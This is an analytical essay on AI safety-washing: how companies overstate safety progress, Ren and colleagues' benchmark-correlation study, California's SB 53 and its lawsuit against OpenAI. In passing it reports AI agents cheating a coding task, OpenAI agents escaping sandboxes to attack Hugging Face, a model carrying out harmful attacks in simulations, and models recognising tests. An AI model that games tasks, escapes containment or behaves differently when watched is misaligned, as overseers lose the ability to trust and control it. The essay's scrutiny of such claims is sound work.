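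This result is impressive, but the method did less well elsewhere. The best method worked nearly as well on new math problems and about half as well on coding. When Anthropic tried it on a much larger model with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some of the agents also tried to cheat. In the coding task, one agent ran the programs to find the right answers instead of having the student learn from its supervisor. The researchers noticed and excluded such results, but the problem was small and they already had the correct answers.

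Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with a single, objective score. Agents can try thousands of ideas when a computer can immediately check which ones work. Much alignment research has no such score, and nobody can look up whether a new method would keep a superhuman system honest. The experiment therefore supports the promise for well-defined problems but does not show whether AI can do the rest of alignment research.

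METR (2026) reached a similar judgement about AI research in general. In observations from September, it found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. It was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR wrote the assessment under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

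Which kind of research speeds up more also matters. Anthropic's threshold concerns progress in capabilities, which AI could accelerate more than progress in alignment. Suppose an advance in capabilities and the safety method it requires each used to take 12 months. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes alignment research only one and a half times as fast, the advance will take six months and the safety method eight. Although both fields would be faster, the dangerous model would arrive two months before the method for controlling it.

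In November 2026 Anthropic adopted an experimental measure that could help with this. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to improve later models' capabilities. According to Lotz, the rule doesn't cover alignment research, so safety researchers could use the new model first. Two weeks would be long enough for another experiment like the one on weak-to-strong generalisation, but much too short for a laboratory trial like the one that left Anthropic unsure about biological weapons.

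## How promises feed safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting work or products as advancing safety more than they do. Promises make this easier, because people who have heard what a technique might achieve one day may not notice when a company talks as if it already works. A company can also narrow its researchers' aims and still benefit from the larger promise it made earlier.

The term "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing". Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, after describing a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in California. Chevron reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though Scholl warned that this claim came from a book hostile to the company. Scholl expected similar behaviour in AI alignment as the field attracted more money and people.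 One reader of the post had heard the term in 2018 among people working on AI ethics, so Scholl may have popularised it rather than coined it.

In January 2023 another forum post, *Beware safety washing*, extended the definition to include misleading people into thinking that safety is a big priority for a company. The post also argued that a company that already has public approval has less reason to do the expensive work that would earn it.

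### Whether intent matters

Hotels put up signs asking guests to reuse their towels to save the environment, which also saves the hotels money on laundry. Scholl guessed that the signs do a little good and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. So from the start, the term covered more than deliberate deception. A footnote in *Beware safety washing* describes a similar range among companies accused of "ethics-washing", from the ignorant to those that lie brazenly.

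Suppose a researcher builds a lie detector that catches 80 per cent of the lies planted in a small model, and reports this accurately in her paper. Her employer's advertising staff then announce that the company's chatbot "is protected by lie-detection technology", though nobody has tested the detector on the chatbot. Only the advertisement is safety-washing. It would be even if the person who wrote it had misread the paper and believed the claim, because customers get the same false impression either way and the company could have avoided it by asking the researcher.

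Safety-washing therefore doesn't require intent, but the definition needs a limit, or every mistake would count. A reasonable limit is that the claim must go beyond the evidence the speaker had or could easily have obtained. If the figure of 80 per cent was wrong because of a fault that careful checking would have missed, the company made an honest error by repeating it, but it is safety-washing if the company keeps using the figure after learning of the fault.

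A company that expects to have a reliable lie detector by 2030 may be wrong, but its optimism isn't safety-washing, because it doesn't misdescribe anything the company sells today. Breaking a pledge isn't safety-washing in itself either. OpenAI failed to supply the computing power it had pledged to its Superalignment team. It would have been safety-washing if the company had advertised that the team had received it.

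Safety-washing is harder to distinguish from ethics-washing, which exaggerates a company's commitment to values such as fairness. *Beware safety washing* counts it as safety-washing when a company talks about "safety" but means that its AI is unbiased and not hateful. A commenter objected that a developer who wants AI to be harmless in future should make it harmless now, and that people working on present harms can honestly call their work AI safety. This is a good objection. A claim about bias becomes safety-washing only when the company lets people take it as a claim about other dangers.

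### Four ways to claim too much credit

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed the language of 75 safety-related documents from three companies that offer AI chatbots. The documents presented governance mostly as internal committees and selective calls for regulation. They also spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who was accountable. Analysing language can't show whether the safety work was good or whether readers believed the documents. To establish safety-washing, a critic has to compare a specific claim with what the company had done.

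The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accuses the company of claiming credit for safeguards it hadn't delivered. According to the state, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure "sandboxes", closed environments meant to keep a model from doing damage outside. In July its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only from Hugging Face. The state calls the earlier assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

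OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). It also said that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate when it made them, and these steps have little bearing on that question because they came after the attack.

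A company can also describe narrow work in terms of the broad goal. Scholl's example was a new company that planned to train AI models to use every API, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would help with alignment because it involved collecting feedback about people's preferences. Such feedback may well be useful, but it is a small part of making a general intelligence safe. This case is weaker than California's because Scholl had read only the company's website and talked to nobody who worked there, so the post doesn't include a reply from the company.

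Google DeepMind's use of a bias test called BBQ shows how a company can count a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. The example comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a research paper with the same title as Scholl's post. A BBQ question might describe a young man and an old man and ask which of them is bad with computers. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't say, and a model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype. In the "disambiguated" version, the text gives the answer, so a model can score well just by reading carefully. BBQ's creators included that version for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported its results on it as a measure of safety. The company could answer that a high score is some evidence against strong prejudice, since a strongly prejudiced model might ignore the text. Ren and colleagues don't quote a reply from the company.

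Finally, a company can point to its safety team instead of the team's results. *Beware safety washing* warns of companies that feature such a team in the media but give it little power. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented possible case. OpenAI publicised the team widely but, according to Kahn's sources, kept it short of chips. Altman and Brockman defended the company's approach to safety after Leike resigned. The team also did real research, so it is fair to call this safety-washing only if OpenAI used the team's existence to suggest that the problem was under control.

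Individual researchers can exaggerate in similar ways. Ren and colleagues suggest that people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it, even if the same paper by other people would count as capabilities work. They also think researchers describe capabilities work in terms of safety to win grants. Both claims are plausible, but their data are about benchmarks and don't show how often either happens.

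### Measuring how closely safety scores follow ability

Ren and colleagues ran the first large study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than a model's general ability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and adjusted them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the scores, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

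They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well each safety ranking agreed with the capabilities ranking (Spearman's rank correlation). A result of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

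An invented example with five models and two ability tests shows the steps.

| Model | Reasoning | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 40 | −1.41 | 30 | 90 |
| B | 55 | 50 | −0.35 | 52 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −1.06 | 41 | 60 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 0.71 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 75 | 80 | 2.12 | 70 | 80 |

The average is 60 for reasoning and 50 for maths, and the standard deviations are 10 and 20. Model D is therefore half a standard deviation above average on both tests. When two tests tend to rise together, as these do, the analysis gives them equal weight, so D's capabilities score is

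(0.5 + 0.5) ÷ √2 = 0.71.

From weakest to strongest, the models' order is A, C, B, D, E. Their order on truthfulness is A, C, D, B, E, which differs only in that B and D have swapped places. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*) = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ 120 = 0.9,

or 90 per cent. For jailbreaks the squared differences add up to 26, which gives −30 per cent. A developer could expect a higher truthfulness score just from making its next model more capable, but it couldn't expect the same for jailbreaks.

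The table shows some of the real results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation, as judged by AI | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
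| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

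For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and the maths sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and ACT, correlate at 81.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40 per cent low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability and to the computing power used in training. The negative figures mean that more capable models tended to do worse, for example by flattering users more or knowing more that could help someone build a weapon.

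The choice of formula for measuring safety can matter as much as the choice of what to measure. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70 per cent confidence, 70 per cent of them are right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy on a general knowledge test, because the score also improves when more answers are right. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of just 20.1 per cent. A company that used the Brier score to compare its new model with its old one could report better calibration when the model had only become more accurate.

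Researchers have used QuALITY and GPQA to study scalable oversight, and Ren and colleagues argue that many methods in that field are repackaged ways of getting better answers. Their claim is too broad, because Khan and colleagues' debate experiment compared judges' accuracy with and without a debate, and a benchmark's correlation with ability across models can't explain the difference they found. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can avoid the problem by holding the model constant, but say this practice tends to break down once a benchmark becomes popular and developers want a higher score.

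The study shows that there is an opportunity for safety-washing, but not how often it happens. The correlation between safety scores and capability also doesn't establish its cause. Developers with more computing power may also spend more on safety training, so safety scores could rise with capability partly because of real safety work. Ren and colleagues go well beyond their data when they conclude that alignment theory, which reasons about the dangers of future systems, is a "counterproductive paradigm". The correlations show that some benchmarks are poor measures of what the theory is concerned with, which a theorist could accept.

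### Can a gain in ability also be a gain in safety?

One objection is that a property can improve as models become more capable and still matter for safety. A medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is less likely to harm a patient, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger model.

Ren and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that if a problem is likely to shrink as models become more capable, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that will remain or get worse. More capable models can also be more dangerous in other ways, as the WMDP results suggest, so a better truthfulness score doesn't mean that overall risk has fallen. But this argument is about what researchers should work on and how to judge total risk, so it doesn't refute the company's claim about the chatbot's mistakes.

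Whether the company is safety-washing therefore depends on what it says. "Our new model makes fewer medical errors" may be accurate. But "Our safety research has made the model safer" is misleading if the improvement came from a larger training run, and so is "Our models are becoming safer" if errors fell while the risk of misuse rose. Even when an improvement will come with scale, there is reason to work on the problem now, because the improvement may come too late.

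Later evidence supports the suggestion by Ren and colleagues that scores on tests of moral knowledge are more likely to rise with ability than scores on tests of how a model behaves. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Mythos 5 often carried out attacks that it called harmful, so it might have done well on a test like ETHICS. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests of behaviour, which is evidence against the idea that all safety scores rise as models improve.

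The 2024 study didn't consider evaluation awareness. A more capable model may score better on a behavioural test because it recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done. The benchmark would then correlate with capability, but for a more worrying reason than careful reading or wide knowledge. None of this later work repeats the 2024 calculation on current models, and the old percentages may no longer hold. Ren and colleagues print a sample of their scores, and the most capable model in it is Mixtral 8x22B, which is far behind today's systems.

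### Legal and outside checks

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced AI models from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

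The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and the statement must meet both conditions. The advertising staff in the earlier example acted in good faith, but it was hardly reasonable to advertise a detector that nobody had tested on the product. The rule may not apply to them, though, because it covers only catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A company could exaggerate its progress on bias or everyday truthfulness without breaking the rule.

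Enforcement is SB 53's main weakness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies can also black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they have to keep the full versions for five years, so an investigator may be able to compare a public claim with the original.

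A contributor to the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 limits this by requiring them to publish risk assessments. But executives could still say less in essays and interviews, where Amodei made his promise about interpretability and was most open about its uncertainty. If the rule discouraged candour as much as exaggeration, the public would be worse informed.

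The state's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Smalley reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants the court to stop the practices, return money people lost because of them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted every misleading statement as one violation, 1,000 of them would cost a defendant $2.5 million, a small sum for OpenAI. The evidence may matter more than the penalties, because a trial could show what OpenAI's staff knew about the sandboxes when the company was praising them. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents.

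Other states have also sued OpenAI over its safety claims. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a consumer protection suit over harmful advice and a product that Texas calls addictive to children. These harms are easier to explain to a jury than a claim about interpretability. A court would struggle to decide whether "most model problems" are now detectable, though it can decide whether a company monitored its agents around the clock.

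Outside auditors could examine such technical claims before anyone sues. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, a date the California Assembly chose to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later removed the requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Six companies have now voluntarily committed to hiring auditors under the White House Accord.

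An auditor could use Ren and colleagues' method to check whether a model's safety score rose by more than its greater ability would predict. For a claim about interpretability, the auditor could check whether the company had tested the tool on the product it advertises. But a company can advertise the auditor's name instead of the findings, much as it might advertise a safety team. A commenter on *Beware safety washing* who had studied the Fair Trade movement thought that large companies' involvement had weakened its standards and led to more weak certificates. The commenter called this only weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason to publish what an auditor looked for and failed to find.

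### Are these checks a distraction?

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, doubt that better checks on safety claims would hold AI companies accountable. They argue that critics and regulators concentrate on "decoys", which draw attention to technical details while a small group of companies and investors gains control of money, data centres and labour. They describe five:

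- endless debate about what AI is
- talk of its progress as inevitable
- predictions of disruption to jobs
- concern with safety
- regulation that strengthens established companies

Nobody has to plan a decoy, and well-meaning critics can create one.

The safety decoy leads people to ask whether a system is safe enough and to overlook who owns it and who profits. On this view, even if California won its case and OpenAI built a better sandbox, the company's power could stay the same, or grow because the public trusted it more. The regulatory decoy explains why a company might welcome rules. Vertesi and colleagues cite Altman's May 2023 request to the US Senate for an agency to license AI developers, since licences can protect existing companies from newcomers. They prefer stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on capital gains and an end to tax loopholes for investors.

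This argument covers a case that a study of safety-washing would miss, because an honest safety claim can also increase a company's power. Exposing false claims won't help people who object to that power. Some regulation does favour large companies, and Vertesi and colleagues are right to ask who benefits from it.

However, the theory is hard to refute. If ignoring safety helps the companies and criticising their safety claims also helps them, almost any behaviour fits. The paper doesn't compare cases to show that attention to safety claims reduced support for measures such as antitrust enforcement. In the theory, the technology's capabilities also matter less than the networks behind it. That view became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. Breaking up OpenAI might have reduced its influence, but somebody would still have needed to check whether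 its sandbox worked. Vertesi and colleagues say they don't want to denigrate work on particular AI harms, and a legislature could pursue both antitrust enforcement and safety checks.

### Careless accusations

Critics can misuse the charge of safety-washing too. Another commenter on *Beware safety washing* pointed out that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The commenter feared people would use the term as a "bludgeon" against anyone who preferred a different approach. The post's author accepted the point but doubted that people know much more about the right approach to climate or animal welfare.

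One of the post's warning signs is that a company picks a convenient approach to safety and concentrates on it. This would implicate nearly every company and university, because almost all of them work on what they are good at. Even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that interpretability has produced very little, a company that funds it and reports the results accurately isn't safety-washing. Careless accusations also punish companies for candour, because critics can quote a disappointing result only if the company publishes it.

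To fairly accuse a company of safety-washing, a critic should quote its claim, compare the claim with the evidence the company had, and give the company a chance to reply. By this standard, Anthropic's announcement that it had met its goal for finding jailbreaks probably isn't safety-washing, because the company claimed no more than its comparison had tested. A critic may think jailbreaks are the wrong problem to work on, but that is a disagreement about priorities. The accusation would be justified if Anthropic used the same result to advertise a model that nobody could jailbreak.
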